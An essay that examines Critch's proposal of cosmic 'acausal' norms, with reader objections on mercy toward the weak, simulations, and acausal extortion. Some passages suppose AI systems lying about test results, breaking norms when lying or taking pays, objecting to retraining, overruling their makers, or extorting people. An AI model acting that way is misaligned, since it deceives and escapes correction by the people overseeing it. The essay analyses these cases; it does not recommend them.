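A reader of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* searched the page for "singleton" and found it only once, in a footnote to someone's comment. The same reader also asks what would prevent a large coalition of civilizations from regarding humans as people regard coding agents, oysters or mitochondria, which they destroy without concern. The coalition's members could have excellent norms for treating each other and still not recognize humans as the kind of agent those norms cover.

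### Why ask permission from the weak?

Another reader asked Critch why aliens would want consent before visiting Earth, when humans can't contribute much to the acausal economy. Suppose a civilization gains 5 units of value by coming uninvited, and the most humans could do for it is worth 0.01. Then nothing humans offer or withhold can make asking worthwhile. The civilization will ask only if it cares about humans or the norm of consent for their own sake, or if it expects someone else to treat it differently as a result.

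The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expects beings to be less interested in cooperating the more powerful they are. A powerless being would gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, while an all-powerful being that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in cooperating, though the commenter doubts that any being could be in that second position. Uncertainty encourages cooperation, since even very powerful beings may not know how they rank. Pride does too, if some beings punish wrongdoers even to their own detriment. But the commenter sees no reason why these influences should exactly cancel out the advantages of power.

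A commenter on the 2026 essay raised a similar doubt while considering how they treat language models, grass, redwoods, ants, tigers, chickens and dogs. The commenter could see why norms would arise between parties within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power, especially if the parties could communicate or change their strategies in response to each other. People can't negotiate with ants, because ants wouldn't understand the deal. The commenter found it somewhat plausible that agents should respect the boundaries of others moderately less capable than themselves, but wanted a stronger argument before extending this to grass.

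Critch agreed that grass has a weaker claim than humans do, but he warned against treating a small value as zero, because the difference can matter when the numbers are large. The commenter found this fairly persuasive.

Someone else objected that if grass has any value at all, then enough grass must matter more than a human being. Critch asked why each additional amount couldn't be worth less than the last. For example, if the first meadow is worth a tenth of a human and each further meadow is worth half as much as the one before, all the meadows in the universe are together worth less than a fifth of a human. The objector replied that philosophers had already tried this kind of solution on the Repugnant Conclusion, and that it doesn't work. (The Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one.)

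Diminishing value avoids the arithmetic problem, but it would be alarming for those subject to it. In the example, the eleventh meadow is worth only about one ten-thousandth of a human. A strong civilization that valued weaker species this way might be careful with the first one it met and careless with the eleventh, even if the two were exactly alike.

Placing a small value on the weak also protects them only when the strong give up little by sparing them. Suppose humanity would lose 1,000 units of value if it lost Earth, and a visitor gives human losses a thousandth of the weight it gives its own, so it counts the loss of Earth as 1. The visitor would leave Earth alone if it gained only 0.5 by using Earth instead of an empty planet, but would take Earth if it gained 5. People often treat ants like this, walking around a nest on a path and then building a road over it. Critch's norms are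 compatible with this because they are only pro tanto.

The commenter who brought up grass also suggested that only agents able to model the acausal economy take part in it. Ants and oysters clearly don't qualify. Humans might, since some have started to think about the subject, but the reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* warns that humans may not be advanced enough. The reviewer also thinks that agents with less to fear from others will be less persuaded by the usual argument for being nice, which is that others will be nice in return.

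A society's norms can protect those who have no say in them. Infants don't vote, for example, but the law protects them. However, most adults care about infants and all adults were once infants themselves, while a distant civilization may have no such connection to humans.

The forum post *morality as coordination vs altruism* separates actions that are bad because they damage people's ability to coordinate from actions that are bad because of empathy or principle. Harming the powerless can be bad for the second reason without being bad for the first, since the victims have no cooperation to withdraw. The post compares life to a long strategy game in which players have reason to protect coordination throughout, but can do little for the powerless until it makes sense to "cash in your victory points". By this reasoning, an AI that had defeated every rival would be in the best position to show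 mercy, but it would also be under the least pressure to do so.

### Insurance against becoming powerless

A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* proposed that the cosmic population would call it good to exploit sentient beings with no effective power without limit. Critch doubted this, unless nobody powerful was willing to defend those beings. He thinks sentient beings would generally like "some kind of cosmic insurance contract" in case they become powerless in the future. They would therefore want mercy to be a norm, would say so, and would expect most others to say so too.

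He is fairly sure of this, though less sure than he is of the norm against stealing. He isn't at all confident about how many civilizations follow it, but he hopes many do and says that he supports it.

The insurance argument has an important strength, which is that it doesn't need the weak to offer anything. A strong civilization spares them because it might be weak one day. But wanting the insurance and paying for it are different decisions. Let p be the chance that a civilization becomes powerless, L its loss if others then exploit it, and m the cost of showing mercy while it is strong. Let d be how much its own mercy raises the chance that others would spare it. If it had to choose between a world where everyone is merciful and a world where nobody is, it would prefer mercy when

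p × L > m.

But it has a selfish reason to be merciful itself only when

p × L × d > m.

If p is 1 percent, L is 1,000 and m is 1, the civilization strongly prefers a merciful world, because p × L is 10, which is more than m. To be merciful itself, however, it needs to believe that its own mercy raises the chance of others sparing it by more than ten percentage points. If p is only one in 100,000, then p × L is 0.01, and the civilization wouldn't choose the merciful world even if its own choice determined everyone else's.

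Young civilizations still face a serious risk, and so do civilizations that are expanding toward others they haven't met. Even a very strong civilization can't be certain of its position. It sees a galaxy a million light-years away as it was a million years ago, and a rival could have arisen there since. It might also be living in a simulation. Some powerful agents may be cautious because of these doubts, which are similar to those behind the pact in Scott Alexander's story.

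But an agent that fears a stronger rival can also prepare to fight. If using a unit of resources for weapons would reduce its risk more than using it to spare a weaker species, the agent has a reason to choose weapons. It might even take the weaker species' planet for materials.

Insurance companies have trouble when their safest customers leave, because everyone else has to pay more. In acausal society, the safest customers are the strongest civilizations, which are also the ones that have to provide the protection. If they decide they don't need the insurance, the weaker civilizations can still promise to spare each other, but none of them can stop the strongest from doing as they like.

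The strong could also insure only against misfortunes that might happen to them. A powerful civilization could lose its power, but it can't become a species that never had any. It might therefore support a norm that protects fallen civilizations and leaves out species that were never powerful, such as humans. Critch could reply that a norm of mercy toward all sentient beings is simpler, and so easier for everyone to guess. That's plausible, but his wording only forbids exploiting sentient beings "to arbitrary degrees without mercy". A civilization that kept humans in a comfortable reserve without asking them would arguably satisfy this norm while ignoring the stronger one about consent.

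Updateless agents would keep the insurance bargain even after learning that they were strong. A strong civilization that isn't updateless may see no reason to honor a bargain it never made, even if it would have agreed to it in a different situation. The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational self-interest, faces a similar objection, because he asks people to accept constraints they would have agreed to in a hypothetical situation.

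The commenter who had started the exchange also cited evidence from Earth, where many sentient beings are powerless and badly treated, and no one has arrived from elsewhere to make humans behave better. Critch replied that people can recognize a norm even when nobody enforces it. He also thinks it reasonably likely that someone is observing Earth, either as a simulation or as what he calls a vivarium, a world made to house life rather than to imitate another world. The observers might judge how dangerous humans are by how humans treat other sentient beings. If nobody is watching, he thinks Earth's descendants may eventually meet aliens who will hold such mistreatment against them.

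The commenter wasn't persuaded, and argued that observers who could intervene would bear more responsibility than humans for the suffering on Earth, some of which comes from scarcity and necessity. Their failure to step in would show that they don't care very much. The first powerful aliens that humans meet are also likely to be more expansionist than average, because expansionist civilizations are the ones that travel. This is the same selection effect as before, and it is a serious problem for Critch's reply, because the aliens that humans would probably meet first may be the least likely to judge humans by how kind they are.

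Still, the absence of rescuers is only weak evidence about norms. Perhaps no strong civilization cares, but it's also possible that all of them are too far away to have reached Earth, or that they disapprove of interfering without consent.

### A civilization that isn't ready

One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* accepts that civilizations could work out the norms but doubts that they matter to humans now. They describe AI development as a reckless expedition into a jungle of alien minds. The jungle's inhabitants may have reached an equilibrium in which each follows the norms because of how the others would respond. Human explorers who blunder in are not part of that equilibrium, and the inhabitants' normal behavior may kill them.

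The commenter also argues that a norm of consent might not protect humans, because people who build AI systems they don't understand are already consenting, like someone who signs a contract without reading it. Even a being that waited for an invitation might consider itself invited. A more prudent civilization could take care to attract only minds that respect boundaries, but the commenter doesn't think humans are being that careful.

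Critch largely agreed, and accepted that humans seem "quite likely to destroy ourselves with AI fairly soon". He expects the norms to allow civilizations time to discover them, but this helps humans only if the minds they encounter follow those norms.

A norm that almost all powerful minds support can still fail to protect a newcomer who meets many of them. Suppose 99 percent of powerful minds would respect human boundaries, and humans encounter a hundred such minds, each able to take over. If the minds behave independently, the chance that all hundred hold back is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

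## What the proposal implies for AI systems and for people

The first powerful minds humans encounter may be AI systems they built, and Critch doesn't expect acausal norms to make those systems safe. In *Acausal normalcy* he says he is not offering a comprehensive solution to AI safety, and he strongly doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey the norms. He points out that even norms that hold throughout the cosmos are not laws of physics.

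Critch also denies that acausal reasoning makes AI safety less important. He does not assume that every sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the norms, or that an AI that did so would spare its makers whatever goals they had given it. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, he adds that intelligent beings can defect from moral principles if they have enough freedom and too little interest in morality.

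### Is an AI that ignores the norms making a mistake?

One reader asked Critch whether an AI that ignored the norms would achieve its goals less well than if it joined the acausal economy. The answer matters for safety because a more capable AI should be less likely to ignore the norms only if ignoring them is a mistake by its own standards.

Breaking the norms could be a mistake even by an AI's own goals. An AI might want paperclips everywhere, including places it can't reach, and treat its own choices as evidence about others' choices. If civilizations elsewhere would make paperclips for agents that keep the norms, breaking the norms would leave the AI with fewer paperclips, and a better reasoner in its position would notice this.

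If either of those assumptions about the AI is false, there may be no mistake. An AI that wants paperclips only in its own galaxy has no use for what distant civilizations could make. An AI that follows causal decision theory ignores benefits that its actions don't cause, and it could fully understand acausal reasoning without adopting it. It might rewrite itself so that agents who later inspect its code will trust it, but by its own standards it would have no reason to please civilizations that the rewriting can't affect.

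An AI might also accept the acausal reasons but find them too weak. Critch argues in the 2026 essay that norms of this kind are useful for any goal, since being somewhat predictable and easy to coordinate with helps an agent pursue it. That's plausible, but an AI could still gain more by breaking a norm. If a particular lie loses it 2 units of value in cooperation and gains it 3 elsewhere, lying serves its goals.

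An AI that joined the acausal economy might not spare humans. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* takes Critch to imply that a paperclip maximizer that followed acausal norms would be somewhat nice to humans, and finds this possible but far from clear. The norms might cover only civilizations more advanced than ours.

### A little more weight on ordinary values

Critch thinks acausal considerations rarely dominate people's views about AI safety. He thinks these considerations push "a bit further" toward values that many people already accept, such as nonviolence, cooperation, diversity, honesty, integrity, charity and mercy.

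A small additional reason matters mainly when a decision is close. For example, a developer may be deciding whether to hide a fault in an AI system from its users. If the reasons for hiding it outweigh the reasons against by 1, an extra weight of 2 on honesty reverses the decision, but it wouldn't if the margin were 10.

The 2026 essay is more specific about AI. Critch asks seven questions about how AIs, humans and civilizations should behave, and gives the answers that he and some of his "AI co-authors" expect from the cosmic population. As before, each answer is pro tanto and predicts what the population would say if its members were trying to agree.

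| Conduct | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| AIs and humans treat each other with respect and kindness | Good |
| Irrevocably excluding a class such as "humans" or "AIs" from possible coordination | Bad |
| Provisional caution in choosing partners, which rewards visible trustworthiness | Good |
| One civilization or culture destroys another | Bad |
| AIs and humans build the capacity to coordinate across different values | Good |
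| Keeping resource boundaries stable and clear, and preferring consent to seizure | Good |
| Exploring together which moral norms are widely shared | Good |

The second and third answers are more compatible than they may seem. If a laboratory discovers that an AI agent has lied about its test results, caution is a reason to restrict the agent's access until people can verify its behavior. The answer on exclusion counts only against permanently giving up on all AIs. Similarly, a good reason for an AI to distrust one government would not be a good reason to give up on humanity.

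A commenter on the essay, writing with help from an AI, proposed a further norm that it is good to keep the ability to check whether agents act on their stated values over time. Without this ability, nobody can tell cooperators from defectors. The norm would support monitoring AI systems and letting AI systems check whether humans keep their promises.

Harder cases remain unresolved, such as when engineers want to retrain an AI whose values they distrust and the AI objects. Respect counts against overriding the AI and caution counts in favor, but the list doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Critch says his answers are not enough to secure a good future.

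He deliberately omits the detailed arguments for them. He reasons that the more easily other humans and AIs can derive the answers themselves, the more confident people can be that Earth is well placed to discover shared norms. But this is a weak test if the AIs have learned from human writing, and even weaker if their training data included his essay. The wording also makes agreement more likely, since hardly anyone would call "respect and kindness" bad. A more informative question would be whether a stronger party should accept a loss to accommodate a weaker one.

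Critch is less confident about a related claim, which he labels speculation. He thinks it is probably good, by the cosmic population's standards, to acknowledge that AI systems might have inner experiences with moral value. He presents this as a case where his method's result conflicts with what he takes to be a popular human belief. Such cases are useful to him because a method whose results always matched local opinion might just reflect that opinion.

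The most practical use Critch suggests is for AI agents that represent different people and can't share all their data. For instance, two assistants might be arranging a sale while each must keep its client's price limit secret. If both can predict that the other will tell the truth and won't try to extract the secret, they can start negotiating without first writing a complete agreement. Critch compares shared norms to the standard protocols that let different computer networks connect. This use is much less speculative than the rest of the proposal because the assistants are in contact and their designers can test whether they converge on the same norms.

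### Norms that might be easier to teach

In a comment on the essay, Critch conjectures that AI would probably be easier to align with cosmic Schelling norms than with arbitrarily chosen norms, "for better or for worse". He hasn't argued for this. He says the essay doesn't even speculate about it, and that it probably deserves a separate essay.

An AI might be able to rediscover shared norms after losing them. For example, developers might train an AI to follow two rules, "don't take what others control without permission" and "never mention the number 41". If later training damaged both rules, an AI that reflects on how agents get along could find its own reasons to restore the first, but would have none to restore the second.

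However, the AI might rediscover the rule and still not follow it. Critch distinguishes recognizing a norm from adhering to it, and an AI that can predict what most civilizations would call stealing may steal anyway. The conjecture holds only if simple norms are easier to instill as motives as well as easier to know.

The qualification "for better or for worse" is sensible, because if AI systems drifted toward norms with short general arguments, people might lose the values that depend on human history, such as attachment to a particular language or landscape. Researchers could test part of the conjecture by training a model equally on both kinds of rule, training it further on unrelated tasks, and checking which rules survive. They would have to account for human writing, which already gives far more support to the rule against taking things than to the rule about 41.

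### Who might be watching

Another reason Critch gives for humans and AIs to behave well is that how they treat each other sets a precedent, which may affect what other civilizations expect if they observe Earth and later deal with it. He recommends hedging with "boringly robust" norms, which are principles so basic that very different civilizations would recognize them. He adds that this doesn't require deferring to any particular deity or religion.

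He thinks the observers may have made our world, either as a simulation or as a vivarium, which houses life but doesn't have to imitate anything. The two overlap, since a simulation of living things is also a vivarium.

Critch uses a thought experiment to show that a world inside a computer can be a vivarium, a world that doesn't simulate another one. He imagines using a 2040 MacBook to create creatures with 13 tentacles, who build their own computers with "greenstone" circuits instead of transistors. One creature says that if they live in a computer, they must be a simulation of a civilization that hasn't yet built advanced AI. Another replies that their makers may be completely different beings who aren't simulating another civilization.

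If Critch learned that he was in a simulation, he might carry on as if he weren't, to help keep it a faithful copy. If he learned that he was in a vivarium, an artificial world that imitates nothing, he might look for other signs of what its creators wanted. In either case, outsiders could shut the world down if its inhabitants appeared to have bad morals.

Critch considers a vivarium more likely than a simulation because far more vivaria are possible. A commenter disagreed, arguing that our laws of physics are fairly simple, so other civilizations might reasonably think that they describe some real part of the multiverse. Those civilizations would then have a strong reason to simulate a world like ours, but no comparable reason to build a vivarium like it. Critch replied that things can exist without anyone having a reason to make them, as the products of reproduction do.

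Whether simulations outnumber other vivaria depends on how many designs of each kind are possible and how often each design gets built. Nobody has evidence about either quantity, but if there are 1,000 other vivarium designs for every simulation design, and the average simulation design gets built 10,000 times as often, simulations outnumber other vivaria by ten to one.

Another commenter noticed an apparent conflict with *Acausal normalcy*, where Critch had said that simulation requires too much computation to be the main means of acausal agreement. Critch replied that human actions can also matter through proofs about humanity. He expects this effect to be even stronger than that of simulation, because simulations are a special case of proofs.

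The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Critch's earlier complaint was about civilizations simulating each other in nested layers, and the makers of a vivarium have to run only one world. But his claim about proofs skips a step. Even if every simulation amounts to a proof, anyone far away may not be able to prove much about Earth in particular, because they would need to know enough about Earth, or about a class of civilizations that includes it, to start the proof.

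Bostrom thinks a cosmic host of powerful agents probably exists, and he draws a more demanding conclusion for AI than Critch does. He recommends building superintelligence that would be a good cosmic citizen and respect the host's norms. Since nobody knows what these norms are, builders would have to make the AI inclined to discover and follow them. The AI might then overrule its makers for reasons they couldn't check. By contrast, people can examine the argument for each of Critch's basic norms themselves, and he expects the norms to leave room for local ideas of what is good.

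### Acting on one's own morality, now or later

Oliver Habryka, who suggested that the cosmic population would tell people to follow their own morality, also objected on practical grounds that he didn't understand what he was supposed to do with the concept of cosmic Schelling norms. He wanted to act on his all-things-considered morality and expected other agents to do the same. That would sometimes mean choosing an obvious Schelling point and sometimes pursuing his own interests intently. He added that he didn't need to coordinate with cosmic civilizations that don't exist right now.

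Critch called this reasonable and healthy. His only complaint was that "all things considered" should include cosmic norms. He also thought Habryka might find it more useful to ask the same kind of question about smaller populations, such as a group he belongs to or even the competing processes in his own mind.

This leaves little disagreement about principle. Habryka can consider the norms when he deliberates and still give them almost no weight. Whether he should give them more depends on whether following them does any good, and Critch had to argue separately that it does.

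A third participant guessed at where Habryka and Critch differed. If the proposal is right, humanity's greatest success might be to become a good citizen that other civilizations notice and trade with. The participant had the impression that Habryka would agree but thought this could wait until after the acute risk period, when humanity might destroy itself with AI, and that Critch placed more importance on how a species behaves during that period.

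Critch wouldn't argue that it is a stronger consideration, which he called a harder question, but he would argue hard against rounding it to zero. He claimed that paying some attention to norms that work at many scales makes three disasters less likely this century:

- humans and AIs ending up in mutually destructive conflict
- groups of humans fighting needlessly destructive wars with AI
- outsiders shutting down a simulation that contains us

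The first two claims are a reply to the proposal to wait, because they concern the dangerous period itself and neither requires aliens or observers. But acausal reasoning adds less to these claims, because anyone who wants to avoid a war already has reason to look for rules that both sides can accept.

Waiting makes more sense for projects that would take resources from safety work, such as a detailed study of what distant civilizations want. Humanity must survive to become anyone's partner, and if it does, it can return to the subject with better tools. Waiting makes less sense for ordinary conduct, because if outsiders judge civilizations by how they behave under pressure, humanity can't later change how it behaved.

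### People who fear acausal threats

Critch opens *Acausal normalcy* by saying he has thought a lot about acausal trade and proved theorems relevant to its feasibility. He believes the topic contains no powerful information hazards that stand up to "clear and circumspect reasoning".

The claim is narrower than a frightened reader may assume. Even if it is true, the topic can hurt people who reason about it badly or anxiously, and Critch knew of reports that it had. His theorems don't prove the claim. They show how agents can reach agreement by reasoning, and the same logic would work for an agreement to threaten outsiders.

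A LessWrong user called Ofer questioned his decision to publish, asking whether he had discussed the claim with other researchers and whether they widely agreed that unrestricted public discussion does more good than harm. Ofer also asked whether he had considered the status he might gain from publishing, and the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can act alone, so that the most optimistic person decides for everybody. If ten researchers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous idea safe and publishing it, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 65 percent.

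This is a fair challenge to anyone who publishes a new kind of threat, but it is weaker against an essay that reassures people about an old one. Stories about the basilisk had been circulating for years. In May 2023 Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user arrives worried about such threats, so silence evidently hadn't protected these people.

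Raemon quotes a 2014 statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, on why the basilisk doesn't work. Once the AI exists, carrying out its threat uses resources and can't change the past. Some alternatives to causal decision theory might still give it a reason to follow through, but only if the AI and its victim know a great deal about each other. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to such blackmail, even deliberately. The AI would also do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out.

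A commenter objected that carrying out the threat might still pay if it made people even slightly more likely to cooperate. This is the test that A faced when it considered making paperclips for B. The AI has a reason to carry out the threat when

V × [P(you help, given that it would carry out the threat) − P(you help, given that it wouldn't)] > c,

where V is the value of your help and c is the cost of the punishment. If V is 1,000 and c is 1, a difference of just over 0.1 percentage points is enough, so the commenter is right that a slight increase could matter. But the increase has to come from what the AI would really do, and a person who can't tell a real threat from a bluff will respond to both in the same way. The difference is then zero, however frightened the person is.

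This reassurance applies to humans. Another commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that once advanced AI exists, AIs might predict each other well enough for extortion to work between them. The commenter wants AI systems to be as good at philosophy as they are at other things, so that they can correct their users' philosophical mistakes instead of deferring to them. Aligning an AI with its users' values wouldn't be enough if those users told it to give in to a threat.

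Raemon also recommends Critch's view as a calmer way to think about the subject, while stressing that it isn't settled. If humans can interact with one distant superintelligence, they can probably interact with many, so there would be no reason to treat a single hostile one as the only one that matters. Humanity would be like a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have their own laws and relationships.

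At least one anxious reader, who had been thinking about acausal threats for about ten months, found Critch's proposal more frightening because it replaces simulation with argument. Raemon had comforted people by pointing out that they can't simulate an AI in enough detail to make a deal with it, and Critch says that nobody needs to. But although people can reason about what most civilizations approve of without a detailed simulation, they would still need detailed knowledge of a particular AI to tell whether it would carry out a particular threat.

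Critch gives his most direct advice in a comment on the 2026 essay. He warns against locking oneself into a relationship with a specific alien mind that one has imagined or read about, and against committing to self-harm or an obsession because the cosmos seems to demand it. He considers it healthier to think about broad norms that never override everything else, and to remember that human civilization has its own answers. He doesn't claim that thinking is always safe, especially for people who have had a mental health crisis.

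More theory may not help someone already caught in the worry. Raemon describes an anxiety loop in which each explanation leads to another "but what if", and suggests sleep, exercise, company, a therapist, or asking a friend for one or two serious conversations aimed at moving on. He guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30 percent of cases that last over a month. He knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously without being distressed by it, but he hasn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, so his advice is untested.

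Critch suggests that people who are afraid to notice a norm may be confusing acknowledging it with obeying it. A person can see that many civilizations would approve of something and still reject it after reflection. Being free to refuse also helps against threats. If someone would refuse no matter what a threatener did, both probabilities in the test above are zero, and the threatener gains nothing from carrying out the threat.
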